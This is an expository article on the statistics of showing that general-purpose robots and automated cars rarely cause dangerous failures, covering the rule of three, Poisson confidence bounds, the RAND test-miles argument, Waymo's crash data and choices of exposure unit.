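# Statistical evidence for low rates of rare failure in general-purpose robots

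## The question and the statistics it needs

A robot that works near people may injure someone only very rarely, and often the only evidence of how rarely is a record with no injuries so far. Suppose that robots of one model have worked in a warehouse for a combined 2,000 hours without injuring anyone. This record is some evidence of safety, but it is consistent with many injury rates. Robots that injure a person once in 10,000 hours on average would have about an 82% chance of working 2,000 hours without an injury. Robots that injure people five times as often, once in 2,000 hours on average, would still have about a 37% chance.

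The same problem arose earlier in keyhole surgery. As the technique spread, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that after n operations without a given complication, its true risk could still be as high as 3/n. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defines as estimating the probability of an event that could happen but has not happened in the available data. The same calculation applies to robots, provided that everyone agrees on what counts as a failure.

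### General-purpose robots and two kinds of failure

A general-purpose robot is meant to carry out many tasks, including some its makers did not list in advance. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a machine that takes in a task instruction, for example in ordinary language, and readings from cameras, touch sensors and sensors of its own posture, and then changes something in the world. The paper's running example is a household robot that cooks, cleans and does repairs. A welding arm in a car factory, by contrast, follows a fixed set of rules and produces the same result each time.

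A learned policy, the trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements, replaces those fixed rules. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes its control cycle. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, the model selects an action, a controller computes the motor commands, and new readings inform the next choice. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which connect what a network has learned from images and text to robot movements. No engineer has written down what such a robot should do with each object it may meet, so much of the evidence about how it will behave has to come from watching it work rather than from reading a list of rules.

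Observing robots reveals two kinds of failure. A task failure is an attempt in which the robot does not complete its task, whether or not anyone is harmed. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it away, whose gripper closes without securing the cup. The cup stays dirty, but nobody is harmed. A dangerous failure is an event in which the robot's behaviour harms a person or causes serious damage, and it can happen even when the robot completes its task. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy, which counts as a success if the task is to serve food. They also describe a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips, which is a success with minor damage.

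A robot's success rate is a poor measure of its safety. A robot that completes 99 tasks in 100 has the same 99% success rate whether its one failure is fumbling harmlessly with a cup or spilling hot oil on a child. Safety is also harder to measure. Task failures are still common enough to appear in a modest number of trials, but a dangerous failure may not occur in any of the trials a company can afford to run.

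*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute NIST, applies the same mathematics to a catastrophic failure as to a machine setting that has drifted slightly out of specification. It leaves the engineer and the customer to define failure, and advises them to plan more test time and more test units where a wrong answer could injure someone. They need to settle the definition before counting starts, because the same record may contain several dangerous failures if a bruise counts and none if only a hospital admission does.

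### From a clean record to an upper bound

Call the failure rate λ: the expected number of dangerous failures per unit of exposure. Exposure, written T, is the amount of operation over which someone counts the failures, and hours will do for now. (NIST reserves "failure rate" for items that leave service for good when they fail, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for machines that go back to work after a repair. The looser usage does no harm to the calculation below.)

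Divide the T hours into a large number n of short slices. If failures arrive at a constant rate, each slice has a probability of about λT/n of containing one, and the probability that all n slices pass without a failure is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter this approaches

P(no failure in T hours) = exp(−λT).

The higher the rate, the smaller this probability, and the more surprising a clean record would be. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which the surprise reaches a limit chosen in advance. For a confidence level C, written as a fraction, set the probability equal to what is left over:

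exp(−λT) = 1 − C, so λ = −ln(1 − C)/T.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, which gives a bound of 3.0/T, known as the rule of three. The bound is 4.6/T at 99% confidence and 6.9/T at 99.9%. Moving from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes only 2.3 times as much failure-free operation for the same bound, while lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as much at any confidence level.

The rule works equally well for separate attempts. If each of n tasks has the same probability p of a dangerous failure, the probability of none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this approximation for n above 30. At 30 attempts it gives 10%, while the exact value is 9.5%.

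When the record includes failures, the calculation uses the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer, instead of the probability of seeing none. The bound is the expected number of failures λT at which this probability falls to 1 − C, divided by T. For one failure at 95% confidence, exp(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05, which gives λT = 4.74. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation* tabulates these values of λT.

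| Dangerous failures in the record | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.64 | 9.23 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.41 | 11.23 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 10.05 | 13.06 |

The 95% multipliers for one, two and three failures are about 4.7, 6.3 and 7.8. Some published tables, including McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, list 3.69 for zero failures at 95% because they use two-sided intervals, which split the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. If the only concern is that the rate may be too high, the whole 5% goes on the upper side and the multiplier is 3.0.

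Now the warehouse. Ten robots work 200 hours each, which makes T = 2,000 hours, and hurt nobody.

- At 95% confidence the bound is 3.0/2,000 = 0.0015 dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 670 hours.
- At 99% it is one in about 430 hours, and at 99.9% one in about 290.
- Had the robots injured one person, the 95% bound would be 4.74/2,000, or one in about 420 hours.

At 95% confidence, this record of 2,000 hours without an injury does not rule out a rate of three injuries a year for a robot that works 2,000 hours a year. Few owners would accept that rate. The true rate may be much lower, as most owners would suspect, but the 2,000 hours alone do not establish that. To lower the 95% upper bound to one injury in 10,000 hours, the robots would need 30,000 hours without an injury, or about 47,400 hours with one.

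### What the confidence level means

GlobalSpec's *MTBF Confidence Limits, Test Time and OC Curves for the Exponential Case* defines the confidence level as the proportion of samples whose limits contain the true value. For the warehouse result, this means that if the same method were used in many test programmes, the calculated bound would be at or above the true rate for the robots tested in at least 95% of them over the long run. The 95% is not the probability that the ten robots in this warehouse injure someone less than once in 670 hours.

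A light robot with padded arms that folds towels and a heavy one that carries pans of boiling water get the same confidence bound if each has run for 2,000 hours without a failure, because the formula uses only the hours of exposure and the number of failures. Yet few people would think the two equally likely to hurt somebody. Assessing the probability that a particular robot's failure rate is low requires some judgment about the robot from before the test, which the confidence bound excludes by design.

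The bound holds with probability "at least 95%", and for robots with a low enough failure rate it always holds. Even a test with no failures gives a bound of 3.0/T, so the bound can't fall below the true rate when the expected number of failures during the test is below 3.0. It can be too low only for robots that fail more often than that. The guarantee therefore protects against passing a bad robot, but for a good robot the bound will be far above its true rate.

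A bound means very little without its confidence level, because companies can make the same record look better by choosing a lower one. At 50% the multiplier is 0.69, so the warehouse could report a bound of one failure in about 2,900 hours. Engineers often treat the 50% value as an estimate of the failure rate. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a software vendor's reference guide, warns against reading much into it, because it is only the rate at which a test has a 50% chance of finishing without a failure.

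The opposite mistake is to treat the 95% bound as a forecast. At the bound, a hundred such robots each working 2,000 hours a year would injure 300 people a year. That figure is a ceiling, and a planner who budgets for it is treating an outcome the record fails to exclude as the likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that adopting an upper 95% bound out of caution may backfire when the bound is used in further predictions or decisions, and that it is better "to be candid than conservative" about what one knows.

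The formula assumes a constant failure rate and independent exposure. A constant rate means that λ is the same in every hour, on every robot and in every job, including any later hours to which the bound is applied. Independent exposure means that what happens in one stretch of operation does not change the chance of failure in another, so ten robots working 200 hours each provide as much evidence as one robot working 2,000 hours. Correlated trials, which share a cause of failure, provide less.

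### Where the robots work and whom they have hurt

Most public figures cover humanoids, which are only part of the general-purpose class and often perform fixed routines. Chinese makers shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of the world total, and one maker, AgiBot, says it shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot estimates that the number actually working is only in the low thousands, and that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment, according to an investors' blog, Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Humanoids in industry tend to do narrow jobs away from people. At BMW's Spartanburg plant, a Figure 02 robot spent eleven months loading sheet-metal parts in a specially prepared and guarded area, according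 to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. Agility Robotics has machines in nine customer facilities and reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. It kept its earlier models behind physical barriers, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes its first model designed to work without them.

Makers of humanoids told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by one of the robots, but minor incidents have been reported. The same story mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China and one that danced out of control in a restaurant. At another Chinese show, a Unitree G1 turned towards the front row with its arm out and hit a child in the face, according to Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026). Automated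 summaries in the OECD's incident monitor report that a robot ran into and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu (OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*) and that a G1 painfully kicked an engineer while it was copying a person's movements (OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*). In September 2026, a robot kicked its developer at a demonstration without injuring him, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026).

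The makers have an interest in the answer, and their statement covers robots that have mostly worked behind barriers or on a stage. It amounts to a claim of zero serious injuries, but the count of injuries of any kind is already above zero. Neither the statement nor the incident reports give the robots' total operating hours, so there is no value of T to divide the multipliers by.

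## The argument from test miles for automated driving

For cars, the death rate is known because road authorities count both deaths and miles. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, while Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode and had been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none with a death. The absence of deaths is weak evidence that the fleet was as safe as ordinary human drivers, who would have had a 98.6% chance of covering the same distance without a death.

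### Three questions about miles

Kalra and Paddock split the problem into three questions, whose answers differ by a factor of about 40:

1. How many miles without a failure would show that the failure rate is below a benchmark?
2. How many miles would it take to estimate the failure rate to a given precision?
3. How many miles would show that the failure rate is significantly lower than that of human drivers?

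The question about failure-free miles is the zero-failure calculation from the warehouse, done per mile. For a probability F of a fatality in any one mile and a confidence level C, the distance is

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − F).

For a fatality rate of F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and a confidence level of C = 0.95, the required distance n is 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same result. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If they killed one person during the test, the multiplier in the rule of three would rise from 3.0 to 4.74, and the required distance would increase to about 435 million miles.

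To estimate the rate rather than bound it, the fleet has to have some deaths to count. If x people die over n miles, the estimate is x/n, and chance alone moves a count of rare independent events by about √x in either direction. The 95% interval is therefore roughly x ± 1.96√x, and its half-width, as a fraction of the count, is 1.96/√x. For a precision of 20%,

x = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

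To show that automated cars are better than human drivers, the upper limit on the fleet's rate has to fall below the human rate H. The one-sided 95% limit is (x + 1.645√x)/n. If the fleet's true rate is λ, the expected count is λn, and solving for the distance gives

n = λ × (1.645/(H − λ))².

For cars that are 20% safer than people, λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 54 people and the automated cars about 43. The cars pass the test only if they kill 43 or fewer, and cars that really are 20% safer would do so about half the time, so the test has 50% power. To raise the power to 80%, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles, more than 500 years of driving for the same fleet. For cars only 5% safer than people, the distance is 215 billion miles.

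Injuries and crashes happen far more often than deaths, and the distances shrink in proportion. These are Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence:

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
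| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of "billions of miles" therefore applies to estimating the death rate precisely and to demonstrating a 20% improvement over human drivers. Showing that automated cars are no deadlier than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles if few or no deaths occur during the test. Showing that they are safer takes billions only when the improvement is modest. With the exact multipliers for small counts, a test of about 580 million miles can allow two deaths, and cars that are 80% safer than human drivers would pass it 87% of the time. Kalra and Paddock also point out that people might accept cars that are at worst slightly more dangerous than human drivers, and a test of that weaker claim could need fewer miles.

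### The older argument about software

People who worked on safety-critical software already knew this. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The usual target for an airliner's most critical functions is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing to that standard takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or over 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli argued that two popular alternatives do not solve the problem. Extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs still requires too much testing. Running several separately written versions side by side helps only if the versions fail independently, which no feasible experiment can establish at such low failure rates.

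Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument the same year, and Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* cites it as a forerunner of the RAND result. They asked how likely a system that has run for t hours without failing is to run for another s hours without failing, which is a more practical question than whether its failure rate lies below some limit.

The answer depends on what one believed about the rate λ at the start. To represent ignorance, give every possible rate the same weight. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability exp(−λt), so after a clean record each rate keeps a weight proportional to exp(−λt). Scaled so that the weights add up to one, this is t·exp(−λt). A system with rate λ survives the next s hours with probability exp(−λs), and averaging over all the rates gives

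P(no failure in the next s hours) = ∫ exp(−λs) · t·exp(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. When s equals t, the answer is one half. The ten warehouse robots with 2,000 clean hours behind them have an even chance of injuring nobody in the next 2,000. For a 95% chance, t has to be 19 times s, so the record supports that much confidence for only about the next 105 hours, or ten and a half hours per robot.

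Another common way to express ignorance is to weight each rate λ in proportion to 1/√λ instead of equally, which gives more weight to low rates. The chance of driving another s miles without a death, after t miles without one, is then the square root of t/(t + s), or 71% when s equals t. A car that has driven 1 million miles without killing anyone has about a 1% chance of another 100 million such miles with equal weights and about a 10% chance with the 1/√λ weights. Under either assumption, a clean record is fair evidence about a future of similar length but weak evidence about one a hundred times longer, unless there was already good reason to think the system safe.

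### What driverless cars have done since

Waymo, the former Google project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Waymo's public safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

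| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had already found significantly lower rates for the same outcomes at 56.7 million miles. In an earlier announcement, Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 85% and cautioned that it rested on a small number of events. The number is still small. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than it would expect from human drivers, which at a 95% reduction means about 3 crashes instead of 58. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to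 chance, since the 95% upper limit on a count of three is 7.75, far below 58.

Waymo supplies the mileage and chooses the method, so an outside check is useful. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that American regulators require from operators of automated cars. For each of 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, since human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The judgments are subjective, and the mileage still comes from Waymo, because no other operator publishes enough of it to calculate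 a rate. But IIHS does not sell robotaxis, and its researchers also found a large reduction using a different method.

Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports from July 2021 to December 2024. There has been at least one since. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

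The upper bound on the death rate depends heavily on whether one such crash is counted. Over 271.3 million miles, a record with one death gives a 95% upper bound of 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. If the motorcyclist's death is excluded because the car did nothing to cause it, and the record contains no other death, the bound falls to 1.10, almost exactly the human rate that RAND used. Waymo's own rule of counting every crash regardless of fault would include his death. The comparison with the human rate is rough because the national rate includes motorways and country roads, while most of Waymo's miles are on city streets. The record is consistent with a fleet much less deadly than human drivers or one that is no better.

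### Testing the premises

The conclusion that automated cars cannot prove their safety by driving depends on five premises:

- Deaths are the measure of safety.
- The human benchmark is known.
- Miles are interchangeable.
- Driving is the only evidence.
- Proof must precede release.

The argument reaches its most pessimistic conclusion only if all five assumptions hold, but Kalra and Paddock do not believe all of them. They assume the benchmark is known so that the required distances are as short as possible, and they reject the idea that driving should be the only evidence.

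A regulator does not have to wait for data on deaths, which are the hardest outcome to measure. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for each death, so a difference in injury rates can be detected in about one-seventieth of the miles. Serious injuries already show a clear improvement over a distance too short to show any difference in deaths. Whether fewer injuries mean fewer deaths is less certain, because a machine could avoid common collisions that cause injuries and still make rare fatal mistakes. Waymo therefore counts deaths together with serious injuries, so that a system with few injuries and many deaths could not look safe. But the combined count does not establish that the death rate is lower. If all three of Waymo's crashes in that category had been fatal, the rate would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the level of the RAND benchmark for deaths.

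The human benchmark is less reliable than a figure like 1.09 suggests. Kalra and Paddock note that one year's count is only an estimate of the underlying rate, that drivers fail to report many injuries and crashes, and that the rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was back up to 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.34, the required failure-free distance drops from 275 million miles to 224 million, only because a higher human death rate is easier to match.

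Chance variation in the human figures matters much less, because people drive so much. Waymo compared an earlier record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles with human populations of different sizes. Once the human drivers had covered more than 100 million miles, the confidence interval barely changed. The larger errors come from comparing unlike things. The United States has 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compared its own rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would look much worse than it is. The choice of human drivers also matters. The average includes drunk and reckless drivers, and Strigini notes that some people would prefer a target 10 to 100 times stricter.

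Location matters even more. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS found Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The 35% and 90% figures cover different kinds of crash and different years, so both can be right, but neither is enough on its own to show how safe the cars are in that city.

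*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind a calculation from miles. Besides the constant rate and independence already assumed for the warehouse bound, the test miles have to be a fair sample of the miles the car will drive in use. A software update or a change in the surroundings can break the assumption of a constant rate. Strigini explains that the mix of miles matters so much because the main worry with such systems is a flaw in the software or training that makes the car fail with high probability in a specific situation, rather than a part wearing out at random. Test miles that don't include that situation provide no evidence about it, however many there are.

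Waymo's record shows the limits of this argument. Its cities get little or no snow, so its results don't cover driving in snow. The company leaves motorways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and in May 2026 it paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how the cars operate around construction sites. It also pools the miles of successive software versions. It argues, reasonably, that dividing the record would weaken every comparison, and that recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown so fast. But the pooled rate is an average over several versions, and the rate for the version a passenger rides with may be different.

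Kalra and Paddock most want to give up the premise that driving is the only evidence. They recommend simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and mathematical modelling alongside the miles. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Bayesian methods can also reduce the miles required if there is well-founded confidence in the car before the test. All of these methods depend on assumptions. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, on average. A test designed to find as many faults as possible could turn up mostly bugs like these, and fixing them would make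 the car hardly any safer. Driving at random finds fewer faults, but it tends to find the ones that matter in ordinary use.

Whether proof of safety must precede release is a policy question, and in practice companies and regulators did not wait for proof. Waymo relied on its own safety case, a structured argument that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, when it removed the drivers. The statistical evidence came later, from the service itself. Waymo's driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Kalra and Paddock had called for a similar approach, with pilot programmes and rules that change as the evidence comes in. Waymo's injury record turned out well, but nobody could have known that from the early miles, and the people on those streets bore the risk in the meantime. In other programmes, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise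 car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues count both among the events that shut down automated-driving programmes.

### The same premises for a general-purpose robot

The statistics work for robots as they do for cars, with hours or tasks in place of miles. The premises behind the miles carry over much less well:

- Deaths fail as the main measure. At RAND's assumed speed of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours, and they still do not settle the death rate. Agility's 65,000 robot hours are less than a hundredth of that. Robots can also do serious harm that a death count leaves out, such as burns, crushed hands and wrecked property.
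- The known benchmark fails. Road authorities publish deaths and miles for the same roads and years. Cooking, cleaning and repairs have no comparable record that matches injuries with the amount of work done.
- Interchangeability fails worst of all. City streets and motorways differ, but both involve driving. An hour of folding towels and an hour of carrying boiling water have little in common, and an owner may ask for a task that the maker never tested.
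- The premise that operation is the only evidence is false for robots too, which helps. A maker can point to a limit on the force of an arm or a stop that works independently of the learned policy, provided it can show that these protections work.
- Proof before release remains a choice, but robots make the alternative harder to arrange. A maker can collect hours behind barriers first, as Agility did, but those hours contain almost no evidence about how the robot behaves with a person in reach.

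## What to count as exposure when tasks are open-ended

For a single job in a car factory, the American robot maker Figure AI has published five measures of exposure. Its Figure 02 humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts at BMW's Spartanburg plant in 2025, and Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the hours they ran, the parts they loaded, the cars those parts went into, the steps they took and the miles they walked. Neither Figure nor BMW mentions an injury. If there were none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures in each unit:

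| Unit | Amount | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Operating hours | 1,250 | one in about 420 hours |
| Miles walked | 200 | one in about 67 miles |
| Cars | 30,000 | one in 10,000 cars |
| Parts loaded | 90,000 | one in 30,000 parts |
| Steps | 1.2 million | one in 400,000 steps |

All five bounds rest on the same evidence. The robots took about 960 steps an hour, so one failure in 400,000 steps is the same rate as one in 420 hours, even though it sounds better. The unit makes no difference while the robots keep doing the same job, but it matters when someone compares them with another robot or applies the bound to other work, as buyers of general-purpose robots want to do.

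### What makes a good measure

A measure of exposure should be roughly proportional to the risk of harm, so that twice the exposure means about twice as many dangerous failures. It must also be possible to record, and it must mean the same thing for different robots in different places. No candidate measure meets all three requirements well.

| Measure | Does risk rise with it? | How easy is it to record? | Does it allow comparison? |
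|---|---|---|---|
| Operating hours | Only while the work stays the same | Very easy, from the robot's clock | Yes, even with human workers |
| Hours with a person in reach | Yes for blows and crushing, no for delayed harm | Needs sensors that detect people | Yes, if everyone uses the same distance |
| Tasks attempted | Poorly: "pass the salt" and "clean the kitchen" both count as one | Easy, if each instruction is one task | Only with a shared list of tasks |
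| Physical contacts | Yes for injuries by touch | Hard, since light touches go unnoticed | Poorly |
| Objects handled | Yes for breakages, if the objects are alike | Easy in a factory, hard in a home | Within one kind of work |
| Robot-years in a home | Roughly, for a household's yearly risk | Very easy, from sales records | Poorly, since some homes use a robot far more than others |

Exposure should measure the opportunity for harm, and a robot's mistakes should not add to it. If physical contacts are the unit of exposure for injuries, a robot's clumsiness raises the count. Suppose one robot bumps into people 1,000 times in a year and injures two of them, while a more careful robot in the same building touches people 100 times and injures one. Per contact, the clumsy robot looks five times safer, although it injured twice as many people.

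Measuring exposure as hours with a person in reach has a milder version of this fault. A robot that backs away whenever somebody approaches collects few such hours, so dividing by them ignores the safety benefit of backing away. The robot's own sensors also usually measure these hours, so the total leaves out time spent near people the robot fails to detect, whom it is especially likely to hit. A fixed camera independent of the robot would avoid this problem.

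Some harm also comes after the robot has left. Sinha and colleagues point out that breaches of common sense, such as leaving a blanket on a space heater, often take longer to cause harm than collisions do. If the house catches fire an hour later, the robot may have made its mistake with nobody in reach, and a rate per hour near people would not account for the fire.

Attempts are a sound unit of exposure only if they are alike and independent. Zhao and colleagues note that, under these conditions, an attempt can be a trip, a mission or a single situation. But if a robot with a badly adjusted wrist loads a thousand parts in one shift, those attempts are not independent, because the same fault affects all of them.

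### Two robots whose ranking reverses

Suppose robots A and B have each run for 10,000 hours. A has had 2 harmful contacts with people and B has had 4. People were within reach of A for 1,000 of those hours and within reach of B for 8,000.

| Harmful contacts | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 operating hours | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Per 1,000 hours with a person in reach | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A is twice as safe as B per operating hour, but B is four times as safe as A per hour near people. An owner who will keep both robots where they are should use the rate per operating hour, because it predicts how many people each will hurt. A hospital that wants a robot to work among patients all day should use the rate per hour near people. In B's workplace, A would have had about 16 harmful contacts in 10,000 hours, compared with B's 4.

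That prediction assumes an hour near people is equally risky in both places, which may be wrong. If the people near A were mostly technicians reaching into it to clear jams, and the people near B were mostly walking past, A's higher rate may come from the technicians' work rather than the robot.

Six harmful contacts are also too few to establish either ranking. If the robots were equally safe per operating hour, A would have 2 or fewer of the 6 contacts about 34% of the time. If they were equally safe per hour near people, A would have 2 or more about 14% of the time. A better unit removes a bias from the comparison but doesn't make up for having so few contacts.

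### The operational profile

Separating hours near people from hours alone is a simple case of an operational profile, which lists the tasks and conditions a robot meets in use and the share of exposure each takes up. The software engineer John Musa set out the idea in 1993 as a way to test programs in proportion to how people use them. In later slides, Musa (1999) defines the profile as the "complete set of functions with probabilities of occurrence" and gives part of one for a telephone system. Answered voice calls that involve no pager make up 18% of the system's operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%.

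With k types of task, let pᵢ be the share of exposure spent on type i and λᵢ the rate of dangerous failures during that type of work. The overall rate is the weighted sum

λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₖλₖ.

Zhao and colleagues write the equivalent for automated cars as an integral, because speed, weather and traffic vary continuously. The integral adds up the probabilities of all the situations in which the car would fail.

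In an invented example, a household robot spends 60% of its hours tidying, with one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of that task, 39% cooking without knives, with one per 20,000, and 1% on knife work, with one per 1,000. The expected number of dangerous failures per 100,000 hours of use is 0.60 × 1 + 0.39 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.55, or one in about 28,000 hours. If the family starts cooking from scratch and knife work rises to 10% of use, with the other tasks shrinking in proportion, the expected number rises to 12.3, or one in about 8,100 hours. The overall failure rate is then about 3.5 times as high, even though the rate for each task is unchanged.

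### What a change of mix does to the bound

In practice nobody knows the separate rates. The maker has a bound on the overall rate under the old mix and wants one for a new mix, with shares q₁ to qₖ. Each term of the new sum can be written as

qᵢλᵢ = (qᵢ/pᵢ) × pᵢλᵢ.

Let M be the largest of the ratios qᵢ/pᵢ. No term grows by more than a factor of M, so the new overall rate is at most M times the old one, and multiplying the old bound by M gives a valid bound for the new mix. The new rate reaches that limit only if every dangerous failure comes from the type of work whose share grew by the largest factor, a possibility that a record without failures cannot rule out.

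When knife work rises from 1% to 10% of use, M is 10. Suppose the robots had worked 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of one failure in 10,000 hours. Under the new mix, the bound rises to one in 1,000 hours. Knife work alone gives the same answer. The record contains 300 hours of it, so the bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or one in 100 hours. Since knife work is 10% of the new mix, it contributes up to one failure in 1,000 hours of use.

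By the same calculation, the maker could restore the bound of one in 10,000 without collecting ten times the original record. Another 2,700 failure-free hours of knife work would be enough, bringing the total from 300 hours to 3,000.

Any change in the mix of work loosens the bound at least slightly, because the shares add up to one and a smaller share for one type of work means a larger share for another. If the family stops using the robot for knife work, the other tasks go from 99% to 100% of use, so M is 1.01 and the bound gets 1% worse. The robot would probably be safer without knives, but the record alone does not show which work was dangerous.

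Moving Robot A to B's workplace would raise its share of hours near people eightfold, from 10% to 80%, and its predicted harmful contacts would rise by the same factor, from 2 to 16.

The calculation depends on how narrow the types of work are. It assumes a constant failure rate within each type, but "knife work" covers both slicing bread in an empty kitchen and boning a chicken next to a toddler. If the family's knife work shifts from bread to chicken, the share of knife work may stay the same even though the risk goes up. Narrower types reveal such changes, but each contains fewer hours.

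Musa lists reducing the number of rarely used operations as one use of a profile. A robot maker could do this by disabling tasks that make up a tiny share of use but would need a lot of testing. The robot would be able to do fewer tasks, but the remaining record would cover a larger share of them.

### Tasks with no record at all

If a type of task was absent from the old mix, the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is infinite and the record provides no bound for the new mix. This will often happen with general-purpose robots. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every common-sense rule that such a robot must respect, such as not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. But a log can show how often new kinds of task turn up.

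The method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If N₁ of the n tasks in a log are of a kind that occurs only once in it, then

P(the next task is of a new kind) ≈ N₁/n.

If 500 tasks in a log of 10,000 resemble nothing else in the log, the estimated chance that the next task will be new is 5%. A task picked at random from the log has a 500 in 10,000 chance of being unlike the other 9,999. The next task to arrive is compared with all 10,000, so its chance of being new is almost the same. If the tasks are independent, random variation changes the estimate by only about half a percentage point.

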